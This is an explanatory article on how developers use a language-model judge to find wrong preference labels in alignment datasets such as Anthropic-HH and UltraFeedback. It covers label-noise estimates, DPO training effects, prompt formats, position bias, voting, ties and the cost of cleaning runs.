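# Using a language model as a judge to find and correct wrong preference labels in alignment datasets

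## Preference labels and why some of them are wrong

After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions usefully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers add these tendencies afterwards, largely by training the model on judgements of which answers are better. Making a model behave the way people want is called alignment, and the collections of judgements are called alignment datasets.

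Most of these datasets consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. The response marked as better is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Developers like this format because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

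An easier labeling task can still produce wrong labels. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A user who has been collecting date ideas says board games are a great one and asks for others. In the chosen response, the assistant boasts of its expertise in board games and offers to design a custom game for the couple. The rejected response suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a hike or cooking together. The label is wrong, and a model trained on this pair learns from the error.

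### Who does the labelling

Crowdworkers labelled the Anthropic-HH dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how workers from the online job platforms MTurk and Upwork chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked one to continue with. Anthropic vetted workers by spot-checking their writing, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well, but did not filter them on the quality of their labels. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

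OpenAI used a smaller and more closely managed group for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can add many wrong labels to the data. Researchers also label pairs themselves, usually in small numbers to check other labelers' work. Since late 2022, language models have done a growing share of the labeling.

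### What a label does in training

The usual ways of training on preference pairs start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

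Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 2, that response has an 88% chance. The formula therefore allows some labels to favor the worse response, mainly when the rewards are close, but makes such labels very unlikely when one response is clearly better.

The older way to use the formula is to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Developers train it to minimize the average of −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) over the dataset. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write responses that score well.

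Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model can stand in for it. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy from before preference training began. The implicit reward of a response is β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more probable training has made that response, scaled by a constant β. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r:

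$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The size of the change depends on a weight, σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen), which is close to 0 if the model's ranking of the pair already agrees with the label and close to 1 if it disagrees. This weighting makes sense when the labels are correct, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

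When a label is reversed, the same mechanism works against the developer. If response A is better than response B, the model may already have learned this from other pairs and give A a higher implicit reward than B.

| A's current lead over B | Weight if the label marks A (correct) | Weight if the label marks B (reversed) | Reversed ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7 |
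| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

A reversed label always pushes the model toward the worse response, and it pushes harder as the model gets better at telling the two responses apart. Suppose ten similar pairs have a lead of 2, and nine of them are labeled correctly. The nine correct labels push toward the better responses with a combined weight of about 1.07, and the one wrong label pushes back with 0.88, which cancels most of the signal. At a lead of about 2.2 the two sides cancel completely, and further training doesn't make the model more confident.

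That is the milder case, in which errors are random. If labellers make the same error every time, as with the dead links, correct labels may never outnumber wrong ones on pairs of that kind, and the model learns the error as a preference.

### The first signs of noise

Nobody has gold labels, meaning labels made by careful human checking, for a whole dataset of this size. The early evidence measures how often people agree with each other, which would be 50% by chance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers reported that they agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time on average, which they called poor. The comparison covered roughly 320 pairs, and they suspected the sample was unlucky because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

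OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other more often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports agreement rates of 72.6% (± 1.5 points) among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group who produced none of it.

Carelessness explains only some of this disagreement. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion probably wouldn't settle so many disagreements if they were all a matter of taste. Using the majority view of three labellers instead of one labeller's view raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

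An agreement rate gives a rough estimate of the label error rate, e, the share of pairs whose recorded label is wrong. If each pair has a right answer and two equally accurate labellers err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 63% then implies an error rate of about 25%, and 72.6% implies about 16%. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. These assumptions are crude, especially the assumption that each pair has a right answer.

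Evidence from reward models points to a similar figure. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, shuffling the order of the data each time, and averaged their scores. In about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected response had the higher average score, even though the models had been trained on those labels. The researchers then sorted a separate validation set by the same average and had GPT-4 relabel it. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs where the scores most strongly supported the label, 54.4% where the scores were nearly equal, and 16.4% among the 500 where they most strongly contradicted it. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but it and the reward models would be unlikely to agree this closely if the suspect labels were correct.

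### Six sources of unreliability

Someone has to read the pairs to find out why a label is wrong, because agreement rates and score gaps don't explain it. Yeh and colleagues drew 160 pairs at random from Anthropic-HH, 80 from the helpfulness part and 80 from the harmlessness part. Three members of their lab who knew the dataset well relabelled each pair and wrote down their reasons. The original workers had to pick a winner, but these three could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The majority answer became the new label.

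They found the rejected response better in 25% of the pairs, and both responses bad in another 25%. All three gave different answers in under 5% of the pairs. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). With a sample of 160 pairs, each 25% figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and three colleagues from one lab may well share tastes that other people don't.

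The team then went through the annotators' notes on the problem pairs and sorted the reasons into six sources. They give percentages for pairs on which the three annotators disagreed and for pairs on which they agreed that both responses were bad. The last column below shows whether swapping the chosen and rejected responses would correct the label.

| Source | What happens | Low-agreement pairs | "Both bad" pairs | Would a swap repair it? |
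|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | The rejected response is plainly better | 2% | 0% | Yes |
| Subjectivity and missing context | The right answer depends on facts about the user that nobody recorded | 28% | 0% | No |
| Different criteria | One person wants a quick answer, another a clarifying question | 29% | 25% | No |
| Different thresholds | People see the same flaw and differ on how much it matters | 37% | 0% | No |
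| Harm in both responses | Both go along with a dangerous or illegal request | 0% | 39% | No |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | Both are false or miss the point | 4% | 36% | No |

The 2% figure for plain mistakes covers only the low-agreement group, not all bad labels. Annotators tend to agree about plain mistakes, so few of them end up in that group. Most belong with the quarter of pairs where the annotators preferred the rejected response, which Yeh and colleagues don't break down.

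The board-game pair is their example of a wrong label, and swapping the label fixes it. They concede that the user might have meant other board games, but the chosen response doesn't name any of those either. A swap doesn't help when a user planning to rob a neighbour's house asks whether to go late at night and both responses discuss the timing, because the model would only learn to prefer different burglary advice. When a user wants more things to do in San Diego, and one response offers Legoland and the zoo while the other offers shops and craft beer, the right label depends on who is asking. Whether differences of criteria or threshold count as errors at all is a separate question.

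This matters for automatic cleaning because a language model that has to score both burglary responses will usually score one higher. Sometimes that will be the rejected response, and the resulting flag will look exactly like the flag on the board-game pair.

### Four datasets

Most direct evidence on cleaning comes from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025). Yeh and Li built a benchmark, PrefCleanBench, and used it to compare 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets that are widely used in this field.

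| Dataset | Pairs in PrefCleanBench | Who labelled it | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 169,352 | Crowdworkers | Which reply is more helpful, or more harmful |
| UltraFeedback | 60,917 | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, each from 1 to 5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 81,105 | Over 28 annotators with GPT-4's help | Helpfulness and harmlessness, separately and combined |
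| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 | About 1,000 annotators in the US | Five qualities per response, then a direct comparison |

Anthropic says it asked workers on the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH to provoke the model into bad behaviour and to choose the more harmful reply, so their preferences must be reversed before they can serve as harmlessness labels. Yeh and Li instead write that these workers chose the less harmful reply. Anthropic also dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. This removes near-ties, but not pairs in which both replies are terrible and one is clearly worse.

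GPT-4, rather than people, labelled UltraFeedback. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 respond to each, and had GPT-4 score the responses using a written guide. GPT-4 saw all four responses at once, to keep its standards consistent, and had to explain its scores. They chose this method because of cost and because they expected the labels to improve as models did. Machine labels can also be wrong. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, examined the pairs whose chosen responses had the highest overall scores and noticed a strong mismatch between score and quality. GPT-4's own written critiques of those responses were highly negative. Yeh and Li used pairs that Argilla's team had reprocessed, so the benchmark should contain fewer of these faults. *Helpful or Safe?* discusses a subtler problem, which is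 that reducing four scores to a single winner requires a value judgement whenever helpfulness conflicts with safety.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) deals with that conflict by collecting separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. It used mostly machine-written prompts designed to draw out harm in 19 categories, and collected 166,800 preferences. In one published example, annotators rated two answers to a question about breaking into a government database as unsafe, at the highest severity, but found one more helpful and the other less harmful. PrefCleanBench uses the version with a single combined preference, where the annotator has to settle that trade-off. Crowdworkers agreed with researchers 83.8% of the time, more than in the older projects, partly because annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis before deciding.

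HelpSteer2 is the smallest set and the most heavily checked. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response and added two more if the first three were far apart. Agreement on helpfulness started at a kappa of 0.465. Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706, and dropping the pairs that people still disagreed on raised it to 0.791. They discarded about half of all the annotations. A cleaning method has fewer wrong labels to find here than in Anthropic-HH and is more likely to discard good data.

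### A language model as second reader

HelpSteer2 shows that people can clean up labels if enough of them are paid to do it. A cheaper approach is to have a language model check every pair after it has been labeled, which grew out of work that used models to produce the original labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (December 2022) had a model write two responses to a harmful prompt, then asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which response was better according to a written principle. The answers became the harmlessness labels, while the helpfulness labels still came from people. Larger models judged better on 438 test comparisons, and letting them reason step by step before answering helped further.

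For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues made GPT-4 the first quality inspector, because they had found that human inspectors were a bottleneck in an earlier project. GPT-4 examined 20% of the finished labels, and any batch with a pass rate under 80% went back to the annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, but by then GPT-4 and the crowdworkers were hardly independent. Any later check of this dataset or of UltraFeedback by a model related to GPT-4 has the same problem, and may repeat the errors it is supposed to catch.

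Yeh and Li define preference data cleaning as inspecting the whole dataset and removing or correcting the pairs that look wrong. A language model prompted to score or compare the two responses in a pair is called a judge. Their judge was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026, and it could reread all of Anthropic-HH for about $350.

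## Prompting the judge and flagging a label

A cleaning program goes through the dataset one pair at a time, prompting the judge and comparing its reply with the recorded label. Small choices in the prompt affect which labels the judge's replies contradict. PrefCleanBench and an earlier project, CHH-RLHF, both include full prompts, and the two differ at nearly every step.

### One pair from start to finish

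Yeh and Li illustrate the PrefCleanBench prompt with a user's question about the symptoms of caffeine withdrawal. One answer attributes the symptoms to extra adrenaline and lists jitteriness, restlessness, lethargy and drowsiness. The other lists tiredness, poor concentration, trouble sleeping, headaches, muscle pain and vomiting. The second is better because it covers more symptoms and doesn't rely on a doubtful claim about adrenaline. The example comes without a label, so suppose the dataset marks the adrenaline answer as chosen.

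The program first shows GPT-4o the two answers as "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", without indicating which one an annotator preferred. If the prompt included that label, GPT-4o might repeat it, which would not help find wrong labels.

Judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt (position bias), so Yeh and Li put the two answers in random order. The program has to record which came first. In this example, it was the adrenaline answer.

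Yeh and Li ask GPT-4o to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and to consider relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. It gives each answer one overall score from 1 to 10. The first line of its reply must contain only the two scores, and a "comprehensive explanation" follows on the next line. They also tell GPT-4o not to let the order of the answers affect its evaluation, though shuffling the answers is a safer way to prevent order effects.

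Suppose the reply begins "5 8". The program checks that the first line holds two numbers between 1 and 10 and maps them back to the answers: 5 for the chosen response and 8 for the rejected one. Writing s for the judge's score, the rule is:

$$\text{flag the pair if } s(y_r) > s(y_c)$$

Since 8 is more than 5, the program flags the pair. If GPT-4o had replied "7 7", the program would have kept the label, because the rule ignores ties. If the answers had been in the other order, the same scores would have been returned as "8 5", and a program that failed to track the order would have counted them as support for the label. That bug is fairly easy to notice because it inverts about half of the comparisons, which pushes the share of flagged pairs towards 50% whatever the data.

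Some of the judge's replies won't parse, for example because it refuses to rate two harmful answers or leaves out a score. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 judges, checked every reply against a fixed format, and counted invalid replies as errors without rerunning them to get a better answer. In a cleaning run, the equivalent is to keep the existing label and log the failure. Refusals probably cluster in prompts about harm, so the log also helps show which part of the dataset the judge hasn't checked.

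Yeh and Li used this prompt for all four datasets and again to compare the responses of trained models. For the model comparisons, they ran each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the scores. These comparisons covered only 200 prompts at a time, so running both orders added few calls.

### CHH-RLHF: four votes and six types

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) built CHH-RLHF by having GPT-4 relabel Anthropic-HH. They wanted a cleaner test set for reward models, but they cleaned the training data too. Under their prompt, GPT-4 first decides whether both responses are toxic or harmful. If they are, it must reply with a set sentence saying that no choice is possible. Otherwise it weighs helpfulness and harmlessness equally and answers "Response 1" or "Response 2", without giving scores. Liu and colleagues sampled four answers for every pair and sorted the pairs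 into six types.

| Type | What puts a pair here | Training pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | GPT-4 picks the chosen response at least three times | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| Opposite | GPT-4 picks the rejected response at least three times | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| Vague | Two votes each way | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| Toxic | Toxic content (the definition varies, see below) | 634 | 0.8% |
| Repetitive | The two responses are identical | 548 | 0.7% |
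| Empty | One response is empty | 54 | 0.1% |

They kept the first two types and dropped the rest. "Opposite" is equivalent to a flag in PrefCleanBench. Its share is close to what Yeh and colleagues found, where their three annotators preferred the rejected response in a quarter of pairs. The counts add up to 76,256, less than half of the 160,800 training pairs in PrefCleanBench's copy of the dataset. Liu and colleagues probably started from rm-static, a smaller version of the dataset, which they link to in a footnote.

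The paper defines both "same" and "opposite" pairs as those where GPT-4 picks the chosen response at least three times out of four. In the definition of "opposite", "chosen" must be a misprint for "rejected", because the two types would otherwise be identical.

The definition of "toxic" is also inconsistent. In the text, a pair is toxic if its chosen response is toxic, and a toxic rejected response is acceptable. But the prompt lets GPT-4 report toxicity only when both responses are toxic. This may not matter much in practice, because a pair with a toxic chosen response and a harmless rejected one should be classified as "opposite" anyway.

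The order of the responses is a more serious problem. The printed template always puts the chosen response first, so even though GPT-4 can't see the label, its position bias pushes it towards either confirming every label or rejecting every label. If a pair is so close that position alone decides the verdict, a judge that favours the first response will confirm the label all four times, and one that favours the second will reject it all four times. Because the votes are unanimous, neither result looks vague. Unless the team's code shuffled the responses in a way the template doesn't show, nobody can tell how much of the 27.5% comes from position bias.

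Four votes are also a weak test for vagueness. If GPT-4 voted at random on a pair, it would split two–two only 37.5% of the time, and the other 62.5% of such pairs would be classed as "same" or "opposite" by chance. Since 3.1% of pairs came out vague, at most about 8% of the training set could have been judged at random. GPT-4 was therefore mostly consistent with itself, but a strong position bias would also make a judge consistent.

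GPT-4 chose the "both toxic" answer for under 1% of the training pairs, but for 903 of the 2,307 pairs (39%) in the harmlessness test set. Without such an option, a developer cleaning safety data would be asking the judge to pick a winner in many pairs that don't have one.

The last two types, identical and empty responses, don't need a judge because a simple text comparison finds them. Identical responses do no damage in DPO, since the chosen and rejected terms in the loss cancel out.

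### Scores or a direct choice

A judge can score both responses in one prompt, name the better one, or score each response in a separate call. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares these three formats on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of response pairs with human preference labels. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which GPT-4o picked the preferred response, with a tie counting as half.

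| Format | RewardBench, verdict only | RewardBench, reasoning first | MT-Bench, verdict only | MT-Bench, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (1–9) | 84.0 | 85.1 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| Both scores in one prompt | 87.4 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Direct choice | 89.7 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 |

Scoring each response separately came last, mainly because of ties. Newer models still have this problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses to Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and the two responses tied in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 both responses and asked which was better, with a tie allowed, the tie rate fell to 3.9%. Agreement with the reference labels, counting each tie as half an agreement, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

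In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score when it rated them separately, although the reference labels had a winner. When it compared the same two responses directly, it nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. So it could often tell the responses apart, but its separate scores didn't show the difference. Since a tie never produces a flag, separate scoring would have left about 60% of the labels unchecked.

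*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a very different task, ranking descriptions of simulated landings. The stronger of two judges ranked the landings more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because its scores bunched at 0 and 9.

Developers who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible score can partly fix this problem by using the probability-weighted average instead of the most likely score. For example, if the model splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, the response gets 7.5. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy with separate scoring from 84.0% to 88.0% on RewardBench.

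For cleaning labels, scoring both responses in one prompt looks like the best default. It trails a direct choice by about two points on RewardBench and does no worse on MT-Bench. The scores also show how far apart the responses are and whether both are poor. If the developer first flags labels on any score difference, they can later require a two-point gap without rerunning the judge. However, the evidence for this format comes from GPT-4o and smaller models, and Landesberg didn't test it with GPT-5.

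### One order or both

Randomizing the order of the two responses stops position bias from helping or hurting the recorded labels as a whole, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. That requires running the judge on the pair in both orders.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight models on eight benchmarks and found that averaging over both response orders raised mean agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%. Agreement rose from 55.1% to 58.2% on pairs from Anthropic-HH and from 56.4% to 60.8% on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. These models are weak judges by current standards, and a strong judge has less to gain. Li and colleagues reversed the order of the responses in 1,850 pairs and found that JEV, a cheap commercial judge of middling accuracy, changed its verdict on 95 (about 5%). GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent judge they tested.

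Judging each pair in both orders doesn't always improve accuracy. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the more attractive answer is deliberately the worse one, it lowered the 50 models' accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%. Using both orders removed position bias, which had been partly hiding the models' preference for longer answers.

The developer also has to decide what to do when the two orders give different winners. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) falls back on scoring each response separately from 1 to 5 and picking the one with the higher score. Yeh and Li averaged the scores from the two orders when comparing trained models. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that conflicting verdicts still contain information. A small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when they combined its probabilities from both orders before picking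 a winner, instead of calling every conflict a tie.

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used a cautious procedure to label new pairs of short Chinese essays, and the same procedure can be used to check old labels. The judge first had to pass a test on pairs with known answers, and got 16 out of 16. Two separate instances of the judge then judged each pair in opposite orders, and any disagreement counted as a tie. They agreed on 307 of 382 pairs, and Qian trained only on those.

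Caution is more useful when cleaning labels than on benchmarks. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows that verdicts that change when the responses are swapped come mostly from pairs of similar quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, either label is plausible for such a pair, so an inconsistent verdict is poor evidence of a mistake. A tie also loses half a point on the benchmark, while in a cleaning run it only keeps a label that a person has already considered. The simplest strict rule is therefore to flag a pair only if the rejected response wins in both orders.

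### One sample or several

Even with the order fixed, a judge's verdict may flip from one call to the next. This is partly due to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from how providers run the models, which users can't control.

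It is less clear whether voting helps. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the majority of three runs beat the average single run, and that switching off the randomness lowered accuracy. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave such similar scores across runs (a kappa between 0.89 and 0.97) that voting could change very little. Their agreement with human raters was only 0.56 to 0.75, so their consistency didn't make them accurate.

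A second call to the judge is more useful with the two responses in reversed order than in the same order. Either can average out random noise, which is small in recent models, but reversing the order also exposes position bias. CHH-RLHF's four votes would have been more informative if two had used each order.

### Reasoning before the verdict

PrefCleanBench prompts GPT-4o to give its scores first and then explain them. Language models write from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the scores can't improve them. The explanation can still help a person who reviews the flags later, but it may not accurately describe how GPT-4o reached its scores.

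The judge can instead reason before choosing, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Reasoning changed the GPT-4o results above by less than two points in either direction. It mattered more for the smaller models in the same study. The 7-billion-parameter Prometheus-2 reached 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without it. But reasoning usually made results worse with probability-weighted scores, because after reasoning to a verdict, a model puts nearly all its probability on one number.

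*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar difference between weaker and stronger judges. Removing the explanation made most judges less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, the weaker judges got worse, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen 3 models gained about 10 points when they reasoned before answering, with less than twice the computation.

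The kind of prompt matters too. JEV returns a verdict with no written reasoning. Li and colleagues found that it scored within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality and safety, but 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. The two differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The results are still consistent with the idea that a judge can often tell which of two chat replies is more helpful without working through the problem, but has to work through it to tell which of two proofs is correct. Most pairs in Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF are more like the chat replies.

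Whether the prompt asks for the scores or the explanation first also matters less than it did in 2024. Many current models reason privately before they write anything, so they do some reasoning before scoring even if the prompt asks for the scores first. The developer controls the amount of reasoning through an effort setting and pays for the hidden reasoning.

### Ties and "both bad"

The two recipes give the judge different ways to avoid picking a winner. In PrefCleanBench, the judge can give both responses equal scores, which means that they are about equally good and the label can stay. In CHH-RLHF, it can call both responses toxic, which means that the pair may be unfit for training regardless of its label.

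Judges vary in how often they use a tie option. GPT-5 tied on 3.9% of Landesberg's pairs, but the models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which used pairs of search results, tied on roughly 24% to 45%. When those models chose a winner, they were right at least 85% of the time. Frequent ties are a decent trade for that accuracy in cleaning, where a false flag can lead to the loss of a good label. Extra grades of preference are harder to justify. Using the small Llama model, Wang, Zhang and Choi got 74.2% accuracy on RewardBench with two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five.

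PrefCleanBench gives the judge no way to report that both responses are bad. When both responses suggested something harmful, GPT-4o agreed with the label about half the time, so those pairs stayed in the dataset. Yeh and Li attribute this to GPT-4o being forced to choose. It could have given both responses a 1, but the flag rule would have kept those pairs too.

The problem is easy to fix with a second rule that sets aside any pair in which both responses score, say, 3 or lower. The rule uses the existing scores, so the judge doesn't need to read anything again. CHH-RLHF's set sentence does the same for toxic pairs, but it misses pairs in which both answers are false or irrelevant. Those were nearly as common as harmful ones among the "both bad" pairs that Yeh and colleagues examined.

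### Whose criteria

PrefCleanBench applies the same criteria to four datasets whose annotators were answering different questions, and some of the criteria fit poorly. Creativity doesn't obviously improve an answer about caffeine withdrawal, and a judge told to reward detail will tend to dispute labels that favour a short, correct reply. CHH-RLHF has a similar mismatch. Its GPT-4 judge weighs helpfulness and harmlessness equally, but Anthropic's crowdworkers judged only one of the two, depending on which half of the dataset they were labelling.

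The alternative is to give the judge the same instructions as the annotators. More specific criteria often help. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), adding a checklist to the prompt raised a judge's agreement with people on summaries from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.68. On writing tasks, having the judge grade every checklist item before giving an overall verdict raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.79. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that showing the judge human annotations of the same prompt also helps.

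But *CQA-Eval* (2025), which compared GPT-4o with clinical experts on medical answers, found no consistent gain from detailed annotation instructions. They tended to help with factual correctness, while brief instructions worked better for relevance.

The choice also changes what a flag means. A flag suggests that the annotator made a mistake if the judge follows the annotators' instructions, but if the judge follows the developer's own criteria, it may only mean that the developer wants something different from what the dataset was collected for. That is useful to know, but it isn't evidence of a labelling error, so a run meant to find wrong labels should use the original instructions wherever they are public. For Anthropic-HH, that means one prompt for the helpfulness half and another for the harmlessness half.

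### What a run costs

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Yeh and Li's estimate for Anthropic-HH assumes 160,000 pairs with at most 1,000 tokens of input and 20 of output each. At the GPT-4o prices they quote, $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, the sum is:

$$160{,}000 \times \left(1{,}000 \times \frac{\$2}{10^6} + 20 \times \frac{\$8}{10^6}\right) = \$320 + \$26 \approx \$350$$

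Twenty tokens are enough for two scores but not for the "comprehensive explanation" that the prompt requires, so either Yeh and Li cut the replies short or the actual cost was higher. A 200-token explanation would add $256 and bring the total to about $600. Its position doesn't affect the cost, so a developer who is paying for an explanation from a model without hidden reasoning may as well have the model write it before the scores.

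CHH-RLHF's four votes on 76,256 pairs would come to about $660 on the same assumptions.

Li and colleagues measured what judges cost in 2026 on a mixed set of 120 judgements. Per 1,000 judgements, GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18, GPT-4.1 mini $0.39 and JEV $0.044. JEV charges only for input, and its price implies about 1,050 input tokens per judgement, close to the length in Yeh and Li's estimate. The table scales these costs up to 160,000 pairs. Its figure for GPT-4.1 mini with an explanation is based on the assumption that output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, as in the GPT-4o prices above.

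| Judge | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scores only | $346 | $691 |
| GPT-4o, scores and 200-token explanation | $602 | $1,203 |
| JEV, verdict only | $7 | $14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, verdict only | $62 | $125 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, verdict and 200-token explanation | about $110 | about $220 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | $1,949 | $3,898 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, and asking for a written explanation adds about 75%. The GPT-6 figures already include its hidden reasoning, which would cost more at higher effort. A frontier judge is therefore more expensive now than GPT-4o was in Yeh and Li's estimate, but a developer doesn't have to use the most expensive one. GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra across the study's public benchmarks and cost half as much.

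A developer can also save money by giving the expensive judge only the hard pairs. Li and colleagues ran JEV on each pair in both orders, accepted its verdict when its confidence was high, and sent the rest to GPT-6. On RewardBench, GPT-6 judged a quarter of the pairs, and the whole process cost 27% of what using GPT-6 alone would have. At that rate, judging a dataset the size of Anthropic-HH would cost around $530.

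Human labour is still more expensive. Liu and colleagues paid annotators $0.05 per sample and expected each sample to take about 20 seconds. At that rate, getting one human judgment on each of the 160,000 pairs would cost $8,000 and take almost 900 hours.

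## How often the judge is right, and its known biases

A judge can be wrong when it contradicts a label. Its accuracy, a, is the share of pairs on which it picks the truly better response. A developer cleaning a dataset cares more about flag precision, the share of flagged pairs whose label is wrong, and the two numbers can differ widely.

A judge with the same accuracy has lower flag precision (the share of flagged labels that are actually wrong) on a cleaner dataset, because there are fewer wrong labels to catch and more correct ones to flag by mistake. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of 1,000 pairs. If 250 labels are wrong, which is roughly the estimated rate for Anthropic-HH, it flags 225 of those and 75 correct ones, for a precision of 75%. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 45 of those and 95 correct ones, and precision drops to 32%.

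### Accuracy by kind of task

The broadest recent figures come from Li and colleagues, who pooled several benchmarks and sorted the items by skill. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer, and RM-Bench presents the same answers in different writing styles. Guessing would score 50% on all of these.

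| What the judge has to assess | Judgements | GPT-6 Astra | JEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 1,272 | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| Refusal of a harmful request | 1,209 | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| Willingness to answer an acceptable request | 792 | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 3,000 | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| Instruction-following | 355 | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Expert knowledge | 143 | 90.9% | 83.9% |
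| Code | 1,302 | 91.7% | 78.8% |
| Mathematics | 1,179 | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| Logic puzzles | 98 | 95.9% | 68.4% |

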